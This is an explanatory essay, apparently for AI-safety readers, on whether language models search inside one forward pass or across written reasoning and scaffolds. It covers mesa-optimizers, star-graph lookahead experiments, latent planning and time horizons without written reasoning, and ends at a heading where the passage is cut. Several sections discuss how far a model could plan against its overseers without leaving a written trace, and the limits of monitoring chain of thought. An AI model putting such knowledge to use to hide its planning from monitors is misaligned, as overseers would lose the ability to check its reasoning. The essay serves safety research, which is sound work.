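# Search carried out across reasoning tokens and scaffolds rather than inside one forward pass

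## Forward passes, search, and what it means to certify that a model does not search

A large language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. Each token comes from a single run of a neural network, called a forward pass. Answering a question or carrying out a task takes hundreds or thousands of forward passes, with the output of each added to the input of the next. Safety researchers want to know whether these systems search as a chess program does, by setting out several possible moves, judging where each one leads and picking one. Much of the theory on this question concerns what happens inside the network. But a search can also run through text that the network has already written, or through ordinary program code that calls the network repeatedly, and in those cases no single forward pass need contain it.

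### The forward pass and the loop around it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each input token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part lets each position in the text draw on information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part then transforms each position separately. The lists passed between layers are called hidden states. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. GPT-3 had 96 layers, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Specter Of Neuralese*, and *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) puts today's frontier models at around 100.

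After each forward pass, code outside the network chooses the next token, either by drawing one at random according to the probabilities or by taking the most likely one. The code appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Reasoning models use the same loop, but they write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give an answer.

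Sampling interrupts the training error signal as well as the computation. Training adjusts a network by sending this signal, the gradient, backwards through the network's operations. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a gradient cannot pass through sampling, so no gradient runs from the input layer of one pass back through the token to the output layer of the previous pass.

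The next forward pass receives the sampled token, which carries only 17 bits because it is one choice among 131,072 tokens. The pass can also use the KV cache, which holds much more information. The cache stores the attention keys and values from every earlier position so that the network need not compute them again. However, information from the cache can only move up through the layers. When the network works on a new token, layer 40 can attend to what layer 39 produced at earlier positions, but layer 1 cannot reach anything that layer 40 produced there. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, only the sampled token carries information from the top layer back to the bottom. For this reason, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the chain of thought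 as a bottleneck for serial computation.

In a model of 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens, a chain of dependent steps that stays within the hidden states can be at most 100 layers long, however many positions it spans. If the chain also runs through the written tokens, it can be up to 100,000 layers long.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the shorter of these lengths as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable step. They count elementary operations such as additions and multiplications because people disagree about what counts as a layer. For Google's Gemma 3 models at full context length, their upper bounds range from 4,490 (the 1B model) to 11,662 (the 27B model). Sheffield and colleagues define a variant of the measure and find that, across open-weight models, it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly.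 Vegesna and Dahal estimate that the leading laboratories have scaled up the reasoning that models do at run time by a factor of 10,000 in six years. So the growth in serial computation has come overwhelmingly from running the loop for longer.

Looped transformers, a recent design, complicate the phrase "one pass" because they send their hidden states through the same layers more than once before outputting a token. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs a stack of 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. Press reports claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does something similar, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. A looped pass is still a single forward pass, though a deeper one, because the model outputs no token between loops.

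### The parts of a search

Raschka also gives a short example of a reasoning trace. The task is to find two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model tries 5 and 5, gets the right sum but a product of 25, goes back, tries 3 and 7, and confirms that both conditions hold.

This is a search. The two pairs are the candidates, and the check against 10 and 21 is the evaluation that determines which pair is kept. The text serves as memory, since the failed pair remains where later passes can attend to it. Without some such record, the process could keep proposing 5 and 5. Returning to an earlier choice after a dead end is backtracking.

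The same puzzle can be solved without searching through pairs. Half the sum is 5, and the square of that is 25. Subtracting the product leaves 4, whose square root is 2, so the numbers are 5 − 2 and 5 + 2. A network that had learned this rule or memorized the answer would output 3 and 7 directly, and nobody could tell from the answer alone whether it had instead tried several pairs internally.

Outside toy cases, it is harder to say what counts as search. The post *What's General-Purpose Search* grew out of a conversation in which people had radically different ideas of what "search" means. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, find that the standard algorithms all generate candidates, evaluate them and use the results to refine what comes next. They measure optimization in bits, so getting from 2<sup>N</sup> candidates to one solution takes N bits. But they note that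 people rarely go through candidates one at a time. A chess player may first look for threats that any good move has to answer, which rules out most moves without considering them individually, and a network might do the same. Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, lists ten possible substeps of a search, including merging, splitting and regrouping options, and then arrives at a definition broad enough to cover everything. Hudson calls this definition useless because it doesn't help anyone find search inside a network.

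A thermostat that turns the heating up or down by a fixed rule is a stock example of control without search, but Hudson notes that it could also be described as searching over the options "up" and "down". Language models raise a similar question at every token. The network scores each token in its vocabulary and the sampling code picks one, so a commenter on Hudson's post proposed that next-token prediction is already a kind of search. Someone replied that the network's real output is the whole distribution, and that producing one distribution requires no search. The reply seems right. An image classifier also scores every label in its set, and few people would call that a search in the sense that matters for safety. The language model's scores come directly from a learned rule, with no step in which the network takes a candidate token, computes what would follow from it and revises the score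 accordingly.

Planning differs from search. To plan is to choose a present step based on its later consequences, and search is one way to do that. Searching for a pair of numbers does not involve later consequences, so it is search without planning. Someone who leaves home early because the roads fill up at five has planned, quite possibly without comparing several departure times.

### Why a certificate of no search would matter

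Much of the safety interest in search comes from how optimizers have been defined. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no algorithm, and any searching was done by its designer.

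Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches for weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that score well. The trained network may or may not be an optimizer too. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that is one a mesa-optimizer, and they worry that its objective may differ from the one used in training. They imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door happens to be red. Its objective might be to reach doors or to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate just as skillfully but go to the red objects instead of the doors.

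They also give a reason to expect such networks. Suppose that training has P bits of optimization power to spend and that the environment comes in N versions, each of which needs its own policy. A network that can apply x bits of search to whichever version it meets costs f(x) to produce, and the remainder spreads over all the versions. Each version then benefits from

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

When N is small, it can be better to put everything into rules tuned in advance. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the search at run time dominates. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with questionable simplifications. They also list statefulness, the ability to save intermediate results and return to them, as a condition that favours search, because it gives a system more time to compute. Their example is a recurrent network, which carries hidden states forward from step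 to step. A chain of thought, which the paper does not discuss, provides a different kind of state.

A certificate of no search would be a proof, or a finding from interpretability (the study of a network's inner workings), that a specified piece of computation does not carry out search. If the 2019 definition picks out the dangerous systems, a certificate would show that a system does not pose that particular danger. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a scheme, microscope AI, that relies on such a certificate. Developers would train a predictive model, verify with transparency tools that it performs no optimization, and then study what it has learned to guide their own decisions, so that the model never acts. Hudson makes the more modest case that conclusive evidence that a model does not search would suggest that it generalizes less well, which could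 make deception less likely.

It is an assumption that a model that does not search has no dangerous goal. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that they ultimately worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. A network made entirely of learned rules might still push steadily towards one outcome. It may also be impossible to keep prediction free of optimization. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* points out that a model probably has to run some sort of optimization to answer what an agent's best action would be in some situation.

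Failing to find search in a model does not certify that the model does not search. Shirsath (2025), in *Can Transformers Plan in a Single Forward Pass?*, prompted Gemma 2 models for three bullet points in order from least to most compelling and looked for signs of the third bullet before the first one began. Shirsath used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into separate features, and kept only features that were active in the third bullet and in the preamble but not in the first two bullets. Most of the thirty remaining features responded to words with synonyms in both places, and a promising one that seemed to concern love also fired on unrelated topics. Shirsath reported no strong evidence of planning in a single pass and added that "lack of evidence is not evidence of lack". This caution is warranted because, as NicholasKees and janus explain, such an experiment tests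 whether the network holds candidates in a format that the method can detect, and a network may hold them in some other format.

### Four objects that a certificate could cover

A certificate also has to specify what it covers, which for a language model could be the weights, one forward pass, one full response or the deployed system.

A single forward pass is a natural target for a proof because it is a finite computation of fixed depth. The proof would have to show that, between the embeddings and the final probabilities, the network does not generate candidates, evaluate them and choose one, either on a particular input or on all inputs. Limited depth alone does not establish this, because a shallow network can evaluate many candidates in parallel. It could score 1,024 candidates at once and find the best in ten steps of pairwise comparison, since each step halves the number remaining.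 Limited depth does rule out long searches in which each new candidate depends on the evaluation of the previous one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain results. How much search a real network does within one pass has to be measured.

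Every pass uses the same weights, and the weights do nothing until someone runs them, so the statement "these weights contain no search" is ambiguous. It could mean that no single pass searches, whatever the input, or that no way of running the weights produces a search, even over thousands of passes in a row. The second claim is far stronger and would need a different proof.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a full response, which takes many forward passes, as one large circuit. For a prompt of k tokens and a finished text of n tokens, the circuit consists of n − k copies of the network, and each copy takes its input from the prompt and the outputs of all earlier copies. A certificate that the response involves no search would have to cover the connections between the copies as well as the copies themselves. The trace that went from 5 and 5 to 3 and 7 would not qualify for such a certificate,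 whatever happened inside each copy. Neither would a reply to the kind of prompt one commenter on Hudson's post had in mind, which asks for ten options, a rating of each, and a choice of the best.

The deployed system is larger still, since it includes the scaffold (the code that calls the model, sets the input for each call and handles the output) and any tools, stored notes and outside checks such as a test suite. The candidates may be stored in a file, a separate program may evaluate them, and one line of code may select among them. This arrangement is older than language models. Hubinger and colleagues mention that the best programs for Go, chess and shogi at the time combined a hard-coded tree search with learned heuristics. The combination is an optimizer by their definition, but someone who examined the learned part alone might find only good judgement about positions.

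Their definition depends on whether a system searches *internally*, but it does not specify the system's boundary. The reasoning trace is external input if the system is a single forward pass, but the trace and the scaffold are both internal if the system is the whole product. A proof that no forward pass searches could therefore be correct without showing whether the product searches, which is what matters to anyone who uses or oversees it.

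## How far a model can look ahead in one forward pass

The number of layers limits how many results can build on one another before the network outputs a token. A chess program can run longer when the position is difficult, but a forward pass uses the same number of layers however hard the problem is.

### Many candidates at one token position

Within that limit, even a shallow network can compare 1,024 candidates in parallel once it has a score for each one. A layer applies the same weights at every token position, so if the candidates are at different positions, one evaluating circuit (the part of the network that scores a candidate) can run on all of them at once. If the model has to do all the scoring at a single position, such as the last one before its answer, it cannot run the same weights on one candidate after another, and each candidate needs its own copy of the circuit. Training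 would have to produce 1,024 copies, so a transformer is unlikely to learn this kind of search.

A small experiment with two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, fits this argument. Each question listed several pairs such as (2, [3, 2, 1]), where the first number gives the position of a digit in the list, counting from zero. The task was to name the pair whose digit was largest. Both models did best when they could reason in writing. When they had to reply with a single letter, only GPT-4-turbo had some success, and only if the instructions came before the pairs, which let it work out each pair's digit at that pair's own position in the text. With the instructions after the pairs, both models failed. But GPT-4-turbo did almost as badly at reading off the digit of just one pair when the instructions came last. It may have lacked even one working copy of the circuit, in which case the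 experiment is little evidence of how hard it is for a model to have several.

### Star graphs

Much of the evidence on look-ahead comes from a puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). The puzzle uses a star-shaped graph, in which several arms of equal length run from a central node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, as pairs of node numbers, and then gives the central node and a goal, which is the last node of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

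Only the first step is difficult, because after that each node leads to just one other. The arms all have the same length and shape, and the node numbers are random, so nothing near the centre shows which arm leads to the goal. The model has to connect the first node to the goal through every node between them. An easy way to do this is to start at the goal and trace the arm back to the centre. A model that cannot make this connection has to guess, and with *d* arms it will be right 1/*d* of the time.

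Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba (a recurrent network) on up to 200,000 of these graphs, until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than guessing.

The explanation lies in teacher forcing, the standard training method, in which the model predicts each token of the answer while it can see all the correct tokens before it. Once it can see the first node of the path, it can find the second by looking up a single connection, and so on down the arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from his trainer. The shortcut is enough to predict every node except the first, so the model can learn to trace back from the goal only by predicting that first node. Suppose tracing back takes *l* operations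 and the model could use any of *C* operations at each step. Only one of the *C*<sup>*l*</sup> combinations reliably gives the right first node, and a combination with a single mistake scores no better than a random one, so training has nothing to guide it towards the solution.

When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path backwards from the goal, every step became a simple lookup, and even the models trained from scratch learned the task. They also hid the correct answer behind dummy tokens during training, which removes the shortcut. On most graphs the models couldn't fit even the training data, but on some of the easier ones they learned to solve new graphs too.

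For Bachmann and Nagarajan's own puzzle, a few lines of code could recover a plan from a model that fails in this way, although they argue that no program wrapped around such a model could do so. When they made the trained models start from a random neighbour of the centre, the models followed that arm almost perfectly in nearly all settings. The code could therefore start the model on each arm in turn and keep the path that reaches the goal. With five arms this would take at most five tries, and no forward pass would need to look ahead.

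### Twenty steps in six layers

A transformer can learn to search a graph in one forward pass. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer transformer on graphs of up to 41 nodes. Given a start and a goal node, the model had to name the next node on a path between them. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the model has to search from the start to find the goal.

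How far the network could look ahead depended on its training examples. In graphs with randomly placed connections, the lookahead is usually one or two, and a network trained on such graphs got only 26% right at a lookahead of five. Saparov and colleagues then built graphs on which simple heuristics don't help, with every lookahead from 1 to 20 equally common. After training on 883 million of these examples, the network scored at least 96% at each lookahead.

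Six layers could not cover twenty steps at one step per layer. Saparov and colleagues examined the network's attention and found that it works on all the nodes at once. The network stores, at each node's position, the set of nodes that can be reached from that node, and each layer merges these sets. If node 3 is in the set for node 1, and node 5 is in the set for node 3, the next layer can add node 5 to the set for node 1. The sets can double in size at each layer, so six layers are enough in principle to cover 64 nodes. At each lookahead distance, they found this algorithm in 92% to 99% of the examples they checked, compared with at most 5% for an untrained network. This is search inside a single pass, because the network explores many routes and uses the result to choose a step. It also does not need copies of the circuit, because every node has its own position in the prompt.

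The result is limited because the network could attend to the whole input from every position, whereas a language model can attend only to the current and earlier positions. Learning also became much harder as the graphs grew, and using larger networks, with up to 60 million parameters, did not clearly reduce the training needed to solve the task.

### The depth ceiling

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, asked how many steps of look-ahead a model can discover when it never sees easier versions of the problem. They went back to star graphs but asked only for the first node, so there was no later part of the path for the model to cheat on. Each model trained on graphs of a single depth, which is the number of steps from the centre to the goal. To compare graphs with different numbers of arms, they converted accuracy into a skill score,

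skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

where *k* is the number of arms. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. They counted a depth as reached if the model beat guessing for at least one value of *k*, with a strict statistical threshold of one in 100,000.

| Model | Greatest depth reached in one pass |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
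| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted without examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted with a few solved examples | 7 |

Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4 (train it further on the task), so seven steps is a lower bound on what it might learn. They tested the GPT models on only 100 graphs per setting, and GPT-4o had only 100 training examples.

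The ceiling does not come from a shortage of layers, since the smallest transformer had eight and raising this to 16 or 32 did not get it past three steps. During training, the models first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing. After that, they either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or never improved. At depth five, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on graphs with four or five arms but no better than chance with two, three or ten. GPT-4o failed with four arms and did well with all the other numbers. This erratic pattern suggests that some runs happened to find the method and others didn't.

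Models can also apply the discovered method to deeper graphs than they can learn it on. Models trained on graphs of depth five beat guessing at depths up to eight, but models trained directly on depths six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. When the models made mistakes on the deeper graphs, they often chose a node on the correct arm but too far along it. Such mistakes made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors.

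When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out their reasoning, the models solved graphs of depth 20, the deepest tested, after only 20 training updates. They call the written method backtracking, but it means tracing the arm from the goal to the centre. Each node on the way back has only one possible predecessor, so the model never meets a dead end. The control therefore shows that writing allows a much longer chain of steps, but not that it makes search easy. Saparov and colleagues tested written search with dead ends by training small transformers to continue the record of a depth-first search, which follows one route until it fails and then returns to an earlier choice. Three layers were enough to learn this, but the models still struggled as the graphs grew.

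Training can also move written steps back inside the network. Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer to solve two-armed graphs of depth six by gradually removing the written reasoning, doubling the depth it had reached without this help.

Xu and colleagues attribute the success of Saparov and colleagues to an "implicit curriculum". The phrase could mislead, since the training mixed short and long lookaheads throughout instead of moving from easy problems to hard ones in stages. It probably helped that a network that has learned to look two steps ahead has already learned part of looking four steps ahead.

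Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, tested this explanation more directly. Standard language models failed on star graphs of a fixed size, but they could learn small ones after any of several changes that let them practise part of the task, such as mixing arms of different lengths or choosing a node partway along an arm as the goal. Frydenlund also doubts that the difficulty has much to do with planning. In one test, the models had to write down the first and last node of every arm. They could identify the first nodes and the last nodes, and even sort one of the two groups, but they couldn't match a first node to the last node of the same arm. Matching them requires following a path but not choosing between paths. So poor results on star graphs may reflect the difficulty of learning to follow a path internally more than an inability to weigh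 up alternatives.

Xu and colleagues take the depth ceiling as support for monitoring written reasoning, because models that cannot plan deeply inside one forward pass have to write their plans out. Their experiments support this for models that learn only from final answers on problems of one fixed depth. But real training data contain problems of all depths, and the same kind of network planned much further ahead when it was trained on such a mix, so the ceiling does not guarantee that deep planning will appear in the written reasoning.

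### Planned words

Some networks look ahead without being trained on puzzles of this kind. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites 2024 work by Jenner and colleagues that found learned look-ahead mechanisms in a chess-playing network. In language models, the clearest evidence is of the model preparing single words before it writes them.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model plans. An internal representation must cause the model to write a particular word later, and it must also shape the words that lead up to that word. The paper's simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent the noun that follows.

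Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen3 models write "an" when the coming noun requires it, and only those with at least 14 billion parameters did so reliably. They broke the network's computation into separate features and found some that stood for the coming noun, such as "accountant". Switching these features off made the model get "an" right less often, and amplifying them in cases where a model had failed sharply improved performance. The features had much less effect when they could act only on the output directly, not through other features, which suggests that the model does more than associate "accountant" with "an".

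Planning over a whole line of verse is rarer. Hanna and Ameisen cite an example that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a first line ending in "grab it", a "rabbit" feature was already active before the rhyme, which it controlled, and it helped produce a line that led up to that word. The Qwen3 models mostly used a simpler method. They started the second line with little planning and, near its end, used the first line to get the sound they had to match. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for this sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it did not lead up to it any better.

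Ma and Rui show that stored information about an upcoming word can easily be mistaken for a plan. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's hidden states, to predict a couplet's rhyming word from the line break after the first line. The probes did better on larger models in all three model families. Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, depending on the layer, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models had the information at the line break but still used the word at the end of the first line to produce the rhyme.

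*What's the plan?* (2026) points to a similar difference between smaller models. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the line break after the first line, when the rhyme is still to come, but not at the line break after the second. The corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at any line break. A negative result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even one of similar size.

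These results are strong evidence against the claim that no forward pass ever plans. They are weaker evidence against the claim that no forward pass searches, because a model can prepare the word "rabbit" without comparing it with other rhymes. The planning in a couplet also may not belong to a single pass. In Gemma-3-27B, the pass that reads the line break stores the rhyme, and later passes retrieve it through the KV cache, so examining only the pass that writes the rhyming word would miss where the plan was made.

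Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that teacher forcing does little to encourage planning, because training supplies the correct next word even when the model has prepared badly for it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own mistakes, may encourage planning more.

### Time horizons without written reasoning

A broader measure than star graphs or couplets is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a person would need) at which a model succeeds half the time. In September 2026, researchers estimated that GPT-6 Astra's horizon when it answers without written reasoning was probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a range of 8 minutes to an hour. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes.

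The estimate uses the Think Fast suite of 37 benchmarks, which range from arithmetic and chess puzzles to finding sabotage in code. In 31 of them the answer is a single token, so it comes from one forward pass. The method fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates for tasks of different lengths, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works badly for Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks and did not fail often enough on the longer tasks to pull the curve down. The 31 benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with a margin of error from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task in the suite.

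To get a usable curve, the researchers added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This brought the horizon down to 19 minutes. The estimate depends heavily on which hypothetical benchmarks are added. A single one with 32-hour tasks gives 1.6 hours, while twenty that start at one hour give 13 minutes. The researchers also tried leaving out the benchmarks where scores hardly varied, which gave about 9 minutes, but this discards Astra's best results, so the figure is probably too low.

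They defend the zeros by arguing that nobody would expect a model to do 32 hours of work without writing anything down, and that Astra already does poorly on some short puzzles. A critic replied that this doesn't justify zeros for tasks of two to four hours, where Astra might succeed about half the time. In the critic's view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, and we can say only that it would probably be above 8 minutes. The critic's argument is stronger, because the upper end of the published range comes almost entirely from the assumed zeros. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also loose, since GPT-5.5's margin of error runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes and its estimate involved no invented benchmarks. Still, Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, so there is little doubt that performance improved.

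The horizon for 80% success is much shorter, at about one minute on the real benchmarks and a minute and a half with the invented ones added. Both the 50% and 80% horizons matter for the risk that a model plans against its overseers without leaving a written trace. A plan that works half the time may be enough for a single attempt, but a plan with many parts needs each part to be reliable.

A model can also answer quickly from memory or by a learned rule, so its time horizon doesn't measure search. Scores on individual benchmarks are more informative. Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds on KenKen (a number puzzle on a grid), 17 seconds on the Tower of London (rearranging balls on pegs), 28 seconds on crosswords and 90 seconds on sudoku, compared with 24 minutes on competition mathematics. People often solve the puzzles by trying something and going back when it fails, and a single pass seems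 weakest at this. Chess is a partial exception, since Astra solved 78% of the chess puzzles and GPT-5.5 only 34%. Astra also made no mistakes on a test that chains up to ten lookups, so its limit on star graphs may well be higher than GPT-5.4's seven steps.

The researchers also tested filler tokens, which contain no information about the problem, by adding the numbers from 1 up to as many as 1,000 to the prompt. Each number gives the network another position for parallel computation but does not allow a longer chain of steps. On competition mathematics, 500 filler tokens raised Astra's score by 12 percentage points, from 77%. On graduate-level science questions and a test of computing hashes, the gains were about 4 points. On a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points. At least in mathematics, then, Astra was limited by parallel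 workspace as well as by its number of layers, and a limit measured with a short prompt may not hold for a longer one.

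## How steps that do not search can add up to a search

A model that can look only a few steps ahead in one forward pass may still solve a puzzle that needs twenty steps of lookahead, if it can write between passes. In principle, no single pass has to look ahead at all. Some properties of a step hold however many times it is repeated. For example, a rule that writes only digits still produces only digits after a thousand applications. But steps that do not search can add up to a search, as a tree with seven nodes is enough to show.

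### A search made of lookups

Node 1 of the tree has children 2 and 3. Node 2 has children 4 and 5, node 3 has children 6 and 7, and the goal is to reach node 6. A transcript starts with the number 1, and a fixed rule adds one number at a time. If the last node in the transcript has a child that does not yet appear there, the rule writes the first such child. Otherwise it writes the node's parent. A loop applies the rule over and over and stops when the new number is 6. The result is

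1, 2, 4, 2, 5, 2, 1, 3, 6.

| Last node | Its children | Number written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3, both unvisited | 2 |
| 2 | 4 and 5, both unvisited | 4 |
| 4 | none | 2 (parent) |
| 2 | only 5 unvisited | 5 |
| 5 | none | 2 (parent) |
| 2 | both visited | 1 (parent) |
| 1 | only 3 unvisited | 3 |
| 3 | 6 and 7, both unvisited | 6 |

The whole process is a depth-first search with backtracking. It tried 4 and 5, neither of which was the goal, then returned from node 2 to node 1 to try the other branch. But no step computed what lay below a node or compared how promising 2 and 3 were. The rule wrote 2 first because 2 comes first in the list, and it wrote 3 later because 2 had already been tried.

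The goal doesn't affect any of these steps either. If the goal were node 5, the rule would write the same numbers and the loop would stop at the fifth number. If it were node 7, the transcript would continue after the 6 with 3 and 7.

The parts of the search are in different places. The last number in the transcript is the current state, and the earlier numbers are the memory. The goal test is a line of code in the loop that compares each new number with 6. The test could instead be part of the rule, which would then write "stop" after a 6. Each step would then evaluate one node, but it still wouldn't compare one node with another.

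If the rule's only input were the last number, it would treat node 2 as unexplored on every visit, and the transcript would run 1, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 4 without end.

The finished transcript also shows whether to go from node 1 to node 2 or node 3, a choice that normally requires looking ahead. For a tree of any depth, the right choice is the number that follows the last 1 in the transcript. A pass that reads the transcript therefore needs only a lookup, whereas the models in the star-graph experiments had to look ahead. An agent that moves to node 3 on this basis has planned, because it chose that node for where it leads.

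The drawback is that the sequence gets long. A full tour of a tree with *N* nodes takes 2*N* − 1 numbers, because the process crosses each of the *N* − 1 connections twice. This tree takes 13 numbers, but a tree with two children per node and 20 levels below the first takes about four million, though each step is just as simple.

### One logic gate per token

The tree is a single case, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a similar general result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that pass along 0s and 1s) by computing one gate per forward pass.

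One of their examples has two inputs and two gates. The first gate computes the NOT of input 1, and the second computes the AND of input 2 and the first gate's output. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the first pass computes NOT 0 and writes 1. The second pass computes 1 AND 1 and writes 1, which is the answer. Position embeddings are the numbers the network adds to each token to mark the token's place in the text. In this construction, they also encode the type of the next gate and the location of its inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, and the feed-forward part computes the gate's output.

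A circuit of *T* gates therefore takes about *T* tokens. Any program that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), including one that searches, can be converted into a circuit of polynomial size. A series of passes can thus carry out a search even if each pass computes only a single AND, OR or NOT, which is not itself a search.

Li and colleagues stress that writing a token resets the depth of the computation to zero. They use this to explain an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots instead of its reasoning and did no better than when it answered directly. The dots took up as many tokens as the reasoning would have, but they carried no intermediate results.

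### What a fixed number of layers rules out

These constructions would matter less if a single pass could do the same work. Complexity theorists have studied whether it can by comparing transformers with circuits of limited depth, where depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class AC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. The class TC<sup>0</sup> also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

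According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no intermediate tokens can solve only problems in AC<sup>0</sup> if it stores its numbers with a constant number of bits. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, the limit rises to TC<sup>0</sup>. The proofs replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit and join these circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit has constant depth however long the input is. The TC<sup>0</sup> circuits need majority gates because attention averages over many positions.

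The problem most relevant to search is deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another. Merrill and Sabharwal point out in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that this problem lies outside TC<sup>0</sup> under standard conjectures. If so, no transformer that answers immediately can solve it for graphs of every size. With written steps, a transformer can solve it by depth-first search, using a number of tokens proportional to the square of the input length. The six-layer network that searched graphs in one pass is consistent with this, since its graphs had at most 41 nodes and the theorem implies only that any fixed number of layers fails at some size.

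The gain from writing depends on how many tokens the model can write for an input of length *n*:

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems that a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About *n* | Everything a simple computer can do in time proportional to *n*, and nothing that needs much more than *n*<sup>2</sup> |
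| A polynomial number | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Li and colleagues give a simple reason for the second row. If each written token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens allow only 1,024 transcripts. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. With log *n* tokens, the number of transcripts grows only polynomially in *n*, so the circuit stays within the permitted size and depth.

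For the last two rows, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer. A Turing machine moves along a tape one cell at a time, and a finite table determines what it writes and where it goes next. In the construction, each token records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The network never stores the tape. To read the current cell, it adds up all the earlier moves to get the machine's position, then finds the most recent step at which the machine was in that position and looks up what it wrote there. As in the tree example, the latest token gives the state and the earlier ones serve as the memory.

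In some of these constructions, the steps look like ordinary working. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that five layers are enough to evaluate arithmetic expressions of any length by simplifying them one operation at a time, and that four layers are enough to solve systems of linear equations by eliminating variables. The arithmetic is done modulo a prime so that each number fits in one token. To answer directly, the same transformers would need a width that grows faster than any polynomial, again under a standard conjecture.

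### Trial and error in seven layers

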